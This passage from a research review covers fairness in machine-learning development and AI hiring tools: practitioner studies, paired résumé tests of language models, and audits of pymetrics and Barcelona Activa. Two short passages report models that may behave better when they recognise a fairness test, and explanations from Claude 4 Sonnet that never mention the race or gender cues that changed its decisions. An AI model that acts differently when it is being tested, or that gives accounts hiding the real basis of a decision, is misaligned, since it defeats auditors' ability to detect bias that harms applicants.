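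Some goals are contentious from the start. Passi and Barocas give the example of a US college that splits a $20,000 scholarship meant for one poor student into four discounts for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their fees and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. An ethics review at the beginning of a project could catch a goal like this. At CarCorp, such a review would have approved a plan to improve sales leads and missed the later change of target.

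### Why teams find problems late

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked practitioners what they needed to make their products fairer. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people across the industry. The products included chatbots, web search and automated essay scoring.

Most academic research on fairness treated the training data as fixed and tried to correct the model. Practitioners more often started with the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data. Most of the teams interviewed relied on developers' intuition to estimate how much they needed. One developer said these estimates were often wrong, which was a serious problem when it took two weeks to get an answer.

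Teams also had trouble working out what was missing from their data. Customers of one image-captioning product complained that it misidentified major celebrities from certain countries. Nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like, so choosing pictures to add was hard. A team working on essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in its data. Finding more could mean paying people to score large numbers of essays.

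The teams looked for security flaws before release but usually investigated fairness only after a complaint. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after deployment, despite running user studies. Many teams lacked the data on users' race or sex that they needed to check for unfairness. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it.

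Some of the best fixes were made outside the model. When a captioning product kept labelling female doctors as nurses, its developers replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". This made the captions less informative, but it removed the stereotype without the team having to find the right mix of photographs.

Fairness work also brought little reward. Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritised it "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Interviewees often did fairness work on their own initiative and in their own time.

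### What displaces fairness

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness had grown, that responsible AI work had become more routine, and that more companies used toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lacked training, support from their organisations, and tools suited to their particular products, which are much the same problems that Holstein and colleagues had described.

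*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives a more detailed picture of recent practice. The researchers interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, for an average of 45 minutes each, and sorted the answers into themes. They left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12.

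When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 practitioners left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. When it competed with new features, 16 put the features first, and five put fairness first or gave it equal weight. One manager said a team would give fairness low priority unless it was an explicit product requirement. Others put the client's deadline or the model's performance first. One engineer would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained, which at least gives the customer a chance to decide whether to use the product anyway.

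The interviewees' early concerns about fairness were mainly about data. An engineer in Ecuador described a model trained on American data that did not recognise Black people well. The themes the researchers identified in these concerns covered unrepresentative, unbalanced, badly labelled or missing data, but not the choice of what to predict, which caused the problem in the care-management tool.

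Many teams also could not tell whether they had succeeded. At most three participants reported using metrics designed to measure fairness between groups or individuals. Most of the others used ordinary performance measures or did no formal evaluation. One participant said a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, but Gender Shades had shown that overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Ten said their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements. Without one, an organisation might not be able to work out when or why a target changed, if it changed as it did at CarCorp.

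Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region, and suggest that the weaknesses are industry-wide. Their interviews are good evidence that the weaknesses occur in many places, but 26 people are too few to rule out differences between countries or professions.

Practitioners who care about fairness can suffer when few of their colleagues do. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes the emotional and moral strain on those who repeatedly raise concerns in organisations focused on speed and performance. Over time they may withdraw or come to accept the organisation's priorities. A company that relies on a few committed employees could therefore lose its main check on unfairness without changing any policy.

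### Tracing unfairness to a design choice

Even a team with time and support has to work out which of its choices caused a problem. The students in the classroom exercise by Black and colleagues struggled with this despite their training in machine learning. A group studying finance blamed unequal lending on developers' biases, without identifying a decision through which those biases might have affected loans. A group studying online exams suggested reducing errors by telling test takers what behaviour would trigger a cheating flag. This might help test takers avoid suspicion, but it wouldn't explain why the software had wrongly flagged some of them. Several teams proposed human oversight without considering the effects of leaving the final decision to a person.

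A half-hour exercise can't show how well professionals would do with their own data, but those interviewed by Holstein and colleagues reported similar trouble. They often couldn't tell whether to change the data, the model or something else, and some had spent a lot of time on fixes that didn't work. Of two teams working on image captioning, one collected data only as a last resort because of the cost, while the other started with it.

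Legal caution can further limit the options. In the investigation of Upstart's lending model, the law firm ruled out many standard fairness corrections because they used race to change the model's behaviour. Black and colleagues argue that an investigation of the whole process, including the choice of target, could use race to compare models without making race part of any model.

### What a count of studies can show

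Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, looked at which stages of development researchers have studied. They selected 95 papers and classified them in two separate ways:

- **By stage of machine learning:** problem definition 6, data collection and preparation 25, model development 31, model evaluation 28, monitoring and retraining 34.
- **By stage of software development:** planning 7, design 24, implementation 46, testing 38, deployment 7, maintenance 9.

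Each list adds up to more than 95 because a paper can count towards several stages. Two of the six papers on problem definition also appear under every other stage, so fewer than six focus on it. Thirty of the 34 papers on monitoring appear under testing in the second list, and only nine papers in total appear under maintenance. Much of the work classed as monitoring may therefore deal with testing finished models and cover little of what happens once people use them.

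These counts show where researchers have put their effort, but not where unfairness most often begins or which repairs work best. A stage with few papers might be unimportant, or it might be hard to study without access to a company. The counts also depend on how Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched. They used one database and looked for papers containing both "software" and "fairness". Passi and Barocas's paper does not have "software" in its title, abstract or keywords, so the search would probably have missed it. But Black and colleagues found the same neglect of problem formulation in a separate survey of the research, so the search terms alone are less likely to explain the gap.

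The mapping may also help explain why practitioners find causes hard to identify. Of the 95 papers, 75 deal with finding bias and 56 with reducing it, but only 21 with explaining it. Academics wrote 82 of the papers without a company co-author, and the most common test dataset was Adult, which contains census data. Researchers who start with a ready-made dataset and target don't need to study how a company chooses its own.

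### Who agrees to take part

Many people whom Holstein and colleagues approached declined to take part because they feared bad publicity or the loss of trade secrets. Some distrusted researchers who had published criticism of products without helping to improve them. Those who took part were probably unusually motivated, partly because the researchers had sought out teams whose products had already attracted press coverage about bias. So the average team at the time may have done less about fairness than the results suggest.

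People may also exaggerate their own efforts. This makes the main result from Boufaied and colleagues more believable, because most participants admitted to something unflattering. The participants' answers about what fairness means are less reliable, since the interviewers explained the term to those who didn't know it. No participant agreed to a follow-up, so the researchers couldn't check their interpretations with them.

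A more basic weakness of interviews is that people can't report a choice they didn't notice making. If an interviewer had asked CarCorp's staff about fairness, the staff might have truthfully answered that it never came up. It took someone working alongside them to see that the change of target raised a question of fairness. Yet of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia. Passi and Barocas avoided the problems of self-report, but they describe only one project in detail. They say they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company.

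### The part played by affected people

The people a system makes decisions about seldom appear in these accounts. CarCorp's business and data teams negotiated the target with dealers' wishes in mind, because dealers were the customers. Borrowers supplied the data but had no say in the target. When Boufaied and colleagues asked who helped interpret fairness requirements, participants mostly named technical staff, managers, domain experts and clients.

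Deng and colleagues report that companies have begun to involve more outsiders, such as data annotators, domain experts and end users, though often with friction. But the end users of a hiring tool are usually recruiters, so a company could consult all these groups without speaking to a rejected applicant.

Consultation can also surprise the team. Holstein and colleagues interviewed a web search team that had tried to change its image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men. In user studies, many people objected to the company "manipulating" the results, because they expected an objective picture of society. Women who hoped to run companies might have answered differently, so the result depends on whom the team invites. Neither Holstein and colleagues nor Boufaied and colleagues tested whether consulting affected people made a system fairer, so their interviews offer little evidence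 for or against the British guides' advice to do so.

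## Tests that change only the person's apparent group

In a paired test, researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's group, usually a name, and compare the responses. They can do this without the developers' agreement, which they would need for interviews, as long as they can submit applications. Economists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested a language model.

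### How the test works

The best-known field study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They randomly assigned typically White or African American names to made-up résumés, which they sent in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African American names needed to send about 15.

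Kline, Rose and Walters later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, they report that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points and that the gap varied widely between companies. There was no clear average gap between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

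A model is easier to test than an employer because it can judge each copy of a résumé with no memory of the other, whereas an employer might notice the duplication. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

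Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. In 953 pairs the model accepted only the White-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

To check whether this could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

If the name made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a real gap. Because nothing else differed within a pair, the name must have caused it. Comparing real applicants can't show this as directly, because their qualifications also differ. The paired test is therefore well suited to detecting direct discrimination, though it is narrower than a test of counterfactual fairness.

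### Early results on résumés

The most widely cited early test of language models is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). It used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan added 120 names to more than 500 real résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and checked which names were on the 10% of résumés that matched most closely.

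There were 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every test. These percentages show how often the gap was significant, not how large it was.

The result for race depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. To reflect the US population, they had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. That would still disadvantage applicants with rare names, but it makes the study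 weaker evidence that the models preferred White people as such.

### What newer models do

Gao and colleagues also tested 13 models released since 2024, and none significantly favoured White names. Most other recent studies also find that any gap tends to favour Black or female applicants, though their tasks differed. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made models choose between two equally qualified people. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used pairs of similar candidates in 76 occupations and tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese résumés. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care.

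| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 13 released since 2024 | Accept or reject one applicant; 24,024 pairs per model for race | Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 tested for sex favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points |
| Castleman and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Choose between two equally qualified applicants | White men chosen least often overall; GPT-5 almost even |
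| Bone and colleagues | Ten open-weight models | Choose between two similar applicants; 121,600 decisions per model | Tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Score one applicant; 2,976 pairs in all | Women scored higher with all five, significantly so with four |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | Rate, accept or rank applicants; 40,726 requests in all | No significant gap by race or sex after correction for 36 comparisons |

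When the five models decided whom to shortlist for a job, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points. The data were precise enough to make a gap of more than about half a point unlikely, so this result is not just a failure to detect a difference in a small sample.

The largest bias in these studies was against older people. Bone and colleagues changed the graduation year to suggest that an applicant was under 35 or over 45. All ten models were less likely to choose the older applicant, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. An employer that tested only for race and sex would miss this bias. The test may not isolate age perfectly, though, because the same list of jobs can look less impressive for someone who graduated 30 years ago.

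Bone and colleagues also counted the applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject in favour of a similar rival. These were 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. In the field study by Kline and colleagues, employers' biases varied, so an applicant whom one company treated unfairly might do better at another. If many employers use models with the same bias, that applicant has fewer chances of fair treatment elsewhere.

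### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change since 2023 comes from post-training. In this stage, after a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected a bias in favour of White men, and that some have since come closer to neutrality. But the study included only one model from 2023, so its evidence for a trend is weak.

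Bone and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by comparing each model before and after post-training. On average, post-training raised the chances of Black and female applicants by just over one point. Two of the ten models accounted for nearly all the change for Black applicants. Post-training lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points on average, and did so in eight of the ten models. So post-training probably explains much of the age bias, but it explains the preference for Black names in only a few models.

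The measured bias can also depend on what the model is asked to judge. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. Testing only hiring or only pay would have missed this reversal. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that racial differences were greatest on subjective criteria such as cultural fit.

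Details that have nothing to do with the applicants can affect results as much as their names do. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any difference they measured between groups. A researcher who always listed White names first could mistake this effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake when they reworded the instructions and Black applicants seemed to do much worse, with a change of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and White names had been attached to different applications, and the change shrank to 0.01 once they corrected for this.

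Models might also behave better when a request is obviously a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked openly what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran then disguised the test by spreading the names across applications of different quality. The models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time, but still showed no clear racial gap. A larger follow-up on hiring ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking. This is good evidence that these models weren't hiding a large racial bias in hiring, at least when given short, simple prompts.

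### When realistic details bring out a bias

Employers often give a model more than a résumé and a short instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the extra detail matters. They began with real résumés, changed the names, and told the models not to discriminate. The gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found.

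They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 points for the open-weight model Mistral Small, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the bias was about the same without them.

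The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the instructions limited acceptance to candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

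Since instructions were unreliable, they tried changing the models' internal calculations. As a model reads a text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks compared the average lists for texts about White and Black people, and the difference gave them a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. They then moved every text to the midpoint along each direction:

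v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here *v* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction, *b* is the midpoint and *v′* is the corrected list. If texts about White people averaged 3 along the direction and those about Black people averaged 1, the correction would set every text's value along it to 2 and leave the rest of the information unchanged.

On four open-weight models, this usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from other texts. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

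An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't make this correction, because it can't access the model's internal numbers, but it can run paired tests with its own prompts and company details. These tests are still needed despite Vohra and Ravikiran's reassuring results, because their prompts contained no company details.

### What a paired test cannot detect

Names can affect a model's decisions even when the average gap between groups is zero. If a model rejects 50 people because they have White names and 50 others because they have Black names, the average gap is zero, but 100 people have received an arbitrary decision. Every newer model that Gao and colleagues tested, including those with no significant gap, gave different answers within at least 547 of the 24,024 pairs, or 2.3%. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a related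 problem in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts stayed much the same when the name changed, but the evaluative wording sometimes varied. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group, so an ordinary fairness audit might miss it.

A model can also treat equally qualified candidates equally but often fail to choose the better candidate when qualifications differ. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs in which one candidate had an extra relevant qualification. Llama 3.3 70B chose the better candidate in only about half of these pairs, mostly because it declined to choose. Yet in software engineering, it treated equally qualified candidates as equal 96% of the time.

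The most serious limitation is that real applicants from different groups don't have identical résumés. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model shortlists everyone who has worked for ten years without a break. If 40 of the men and 20 of the women meet this condition, the impact ratio for women is 0.50. But changing the names would not change any decisions, so the model would pass the paired test. The test would also not show whether the employer had a good reason to require unbroken employment.

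Employers can't solve this by removing every sign of group membership. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tried to correct for the influence of protected characteristics and their close proxies, using census and court records instead of hiring data. The correction raised the impact ratio substantially but not to 0.8, because the remaining inputs were correlated with group membership. Even ordinary wording can be a proxy. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that women's résumés more often contain words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contain "repaired" and "competed".

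Paired tests can also miss a badly chosen prediction target. The care-management tool that predicted cost instead of illness would have passed such a test, because race was not one of its inputs.

These tests also don't cover what happens before and after the model assesses an applicant. If a job advertisement reaches few women, few will apply, however fairly the model treats them. A recruiter may also ignore a fair score or follow a biased one. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which many of the 528 participants followed a biased model.

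## Records of decisions by hiring systems in use

Researchers who run paired tests invent or alter the applications, so they learn little about how a hiring system treats real applicants. They need the system's own records for that, and vendors and employers rarely release them. Two studies published in 2026 use such records. One covers a single automated step that 156 employers bought from the same vendor. The other covers a public employment service in Barcelona, where staff and software chose candidates together.

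### How pymetrics scored applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened all of them, using games instead of résumés:

1. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role play a set of online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning.
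2. pymetrics trains a model to tell these employees' results from those of random people in its database.
3. Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games, and the model gives a score from 0 to 1.
4. pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5 and does not recommend those who score below it.

The target is therefore resemblance to the company's current employees, a proxy for being good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how good a proxy it was.

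The records contain the system's outputs, but not who got an interview or a job. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. This assumption is reasonable, though some employers divided the scores into more bands, and nobody recorded how recruiters used them.

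### Adverse impact in individual positions

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact against a racial group if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, as in the four-fifths rule, and the gap had to be too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the recommendation rate of the most successful group, s₂ is the other group's rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

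Suppose a model recommends 60% of 200 White applicants and 44% of 50 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.04, so the position meets both conditions. With half as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 1.44, and the position would not count.

These were the results for the four largest racial groups:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
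| Ratio to the White rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where pymetrics failed the four-fifths rule, although it appears to pass comfortably in the first two rows. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but it is a share of applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one such position.

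Most of these applications would have had the same result without the disparity. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications (about 7%) would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320, which is larger because many more of them applied.

Adverse impact against Black applicants was also more common in some occupations. Among positions with enough data, it occurred in 16.7% of those in computing and mathematics, compared with 3.1% in sales. Adverse impact by sex was rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

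### How totals hide disparities

Opposite disparities can cancel out when an auditor adds positions together. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against White applicants |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against Black applicants |
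| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The finance and warehouse jobs each fail the four-fifths rule, but when their results are combined, Black applicants and other applicants are selected at the same rate. The warehouse job's higher selection rate for Black applicants does not help a Black person applying for the finance job.

Bana used a similar example in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, and said it was roughly the pattern the team had found. But the published counts suggest that opposite disparities cancelling out was only part of the explanation, since 82 positions were adverse to Black applicants and only four to White applicants. A total can also hide a serious disparity in a few jobs if the disparities in many others are mild. Suppose ten jobs each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. The system recommends 55 Black and 58 White applicants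 for each of nine jobs, and 35 and 58 for the tenth. The tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.60, but the ratio for all ten is 0.91, similar to the pymetrics total.

Totals across jobs can also show a disparity that does not exist within any job. Suppose a system recommends 30% of both the men and the women who apply for one job, and 60% of both for another. If 80 of 100 women apply for the first job, 80 of 100 men apply for the second, and everyone else applies for the other job, the system recommends 36 women and 54 men. The ratio of the women's overall recommendation rate to the men's is 0.67.

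pymetrics' own researchers had earlier published ratios for all applications together and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues call this an improper, or at least incomplete, use of the federal guidelines, which apply to each job separately. Their objection also concerns New York, where the official guidance on bias audits appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

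### False alarms and missing data

Testing hundreds of positions separately creates its own problem. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 772 tests of perfectly fair positions would produce about 39 false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which works with p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the real one if the system treated both groups alike. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last one in the list that satisfies

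p-value ≤ (rank / number of tests) × 0.05

It counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. In 100 tests, for example, the tenth-smallest p-value would have to be 0.005 or less. The aim is to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the significant results on average.

The correction reduced the number of positions adverse to Black applicants from 136 to 82. Most of the 82 are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though a few may still be false alarms. The correction probably also removed some real disparities, especially in positions with few applicants.

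Dividing people into smaller groups makes the results harder to interpret. When Bommasani and colleagues split each racial group by sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of the increase from splitting the groups may come from the test itself, which compares every group with the most successful one. The more groups there are, the more likely one of them is to have an unusually high success rate by chance.

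Missing data is a more serious weakness. The records don't give the race of about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing values, and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect that this led them to undercount the harm. They very likely did undercount the people affected, but their percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that allow questions about race may differ from those that don't, and applicants who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

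### Why models that passed before release failed in use

These models had already been through a fairness check. In 2020 pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University for an audit, described in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on past players who had stated their race and sex, and its rules required the model to meet the four-fifths rule. The auditors confirmed that the code followed this procedure. They also fed it deliberately distorted data to try to make it approve a biased model, but did not succeed.

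The auditors had agreed not to examine combinations of race and sex, and they did not audit pymetrics' yearly checks on models already in use. So their conclusion that the release test worked can be correct even though 82 positions later showed adverse impact.

The difference has several possible explanations. The past players in the test may not have resembled the people who applied for a particular job, just as the hospital patients in Yang and colleagues' X-ray experiments differed from one city to another. A model that barely reaches 0.8 on one sample can easily fall below it on the next. pymetrics also altered its process for some clients. Bommasani and colleagues' data do not show which of these explanations apply, but each is a reason for an employer to repeat the test on its own applicants.

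### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also followed people who applied to several positions. They call it systemic rejection when someone gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. Among people who applied to four positions, this happened to 10%. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%:

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 = 0.031

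The researchers made a more careful comparison using the actual rejection rate of each position. The observed rate of systemic rejection was still higher than the rate calculated this way, whatever the number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation. About 84% of applicants applied to just one position.

In a few cases, an applicant got the same score from two companies because both used the same model. Employers shared 42 of the models. More often the models differed but used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. Someone who played the games badly because of a headache could therefore lose chances at several companies for most of a year.

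To find out whether people could escape systemic rejection by applying elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, which was possible because the models always give the same score for the same game results. All 939 people with usable results received recommendations from at least 52 models. The researchers then limited each person to positions connected to their real applications through other applicants. People made an average of 1.24 applications, but would have needed 25 to reduce the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

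The evidence that sharing a vendor causes the extra rejections is weaker. Some applicants are less suited to a type of work than others, so employers using separate methods would also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability and acknowledge that this limits the finding.

For comparison, rejections in the field study by Kline, Rose and Walters, which used fictional applications, followed the pattern expected of independent decisions. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that market concentration matters. But Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the study had no weak candidates whom every employer would have reason to reject. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to employers that used different vendors.

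The market for hiring algorithms is concentrated. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. If a widely used vendor's models consistently underrate a person, that person may be unemployed for a long time, even if they don't belong to any group that discrimination law protects.

### From vacancy to shortlist in Barcelona

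Where the pymetrics records cover one step at many employers, Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the whole process at one organisation. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. It searches for candidates using TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
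2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and search words.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the final decision.

Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less equal:

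| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and poorly paid work, but worse for full-time and better-paid work. The platform and analysts also matched women to vacancies with lower pay. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already a large majority, their share rose.

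Galdón-Clavell correctly argues that an auditor who checked only the hiring totals would have called this system fair. However, the equal totals are for hiring and the low ratios are for shortlisting, so the contrast is not simply due to opposite disparities cancelling out. Total shortlisting rates showed a gap in 2017 even without dividing up the vacancies. The hiring figures are also less reliable, because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers after sending a shortlist.

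The salary figures also need caution because many vacancies probably had no recorded salary. Men's shortlisting rate in each of the three salary bands was lower than the 11.89% reported for men overall, which could not happen if the bands covered every record.

### What might explain the gap in Barcelona

The records contain no information about candidates' skills or work experience, so we cannot tell whether the men shortlisted for full-time jobs had more relevant experience than the women. Women's preferences for other jobs could also have affected the matches, because analysts searched candidates' profiles, which reflect the training and jobs that people had chosen or been able to get. Galdón-Clavell therefore goes too far in ruling out this explanation on the grounds that analysts, not candidates, decided which vacancies to match them with.

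Education may be part of the explanation. The agency shortlisted candidates with degrees and other higher qualifications at rates about 40% lower than school leavers, perhaps because many vacancies were for junior jobs. Women made up 58% to 62% of several of the better-educated groups, but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. An analyst who avoided "overqualified" candidates would therefore have shortlisted fewer women without considering anyone's sex. Whether avoiding these candidates would be justified depends on the job.

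Chance is unlikely to explain the main gaps, because their p-values were below 0.001. But Galdón-Clavell made dozens of comparisons, by sector, salary, age, education and origin, and reports no correction like the one in the pymetrics study. The same person can also appear in many records, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

The evidence for small groups is much weaker. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but this rests on 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist. The study also reports that 0.077% of 242 candidates from outside the European Union were forwarded to employers. That is about a fifth of one person, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

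### A group with no records at all

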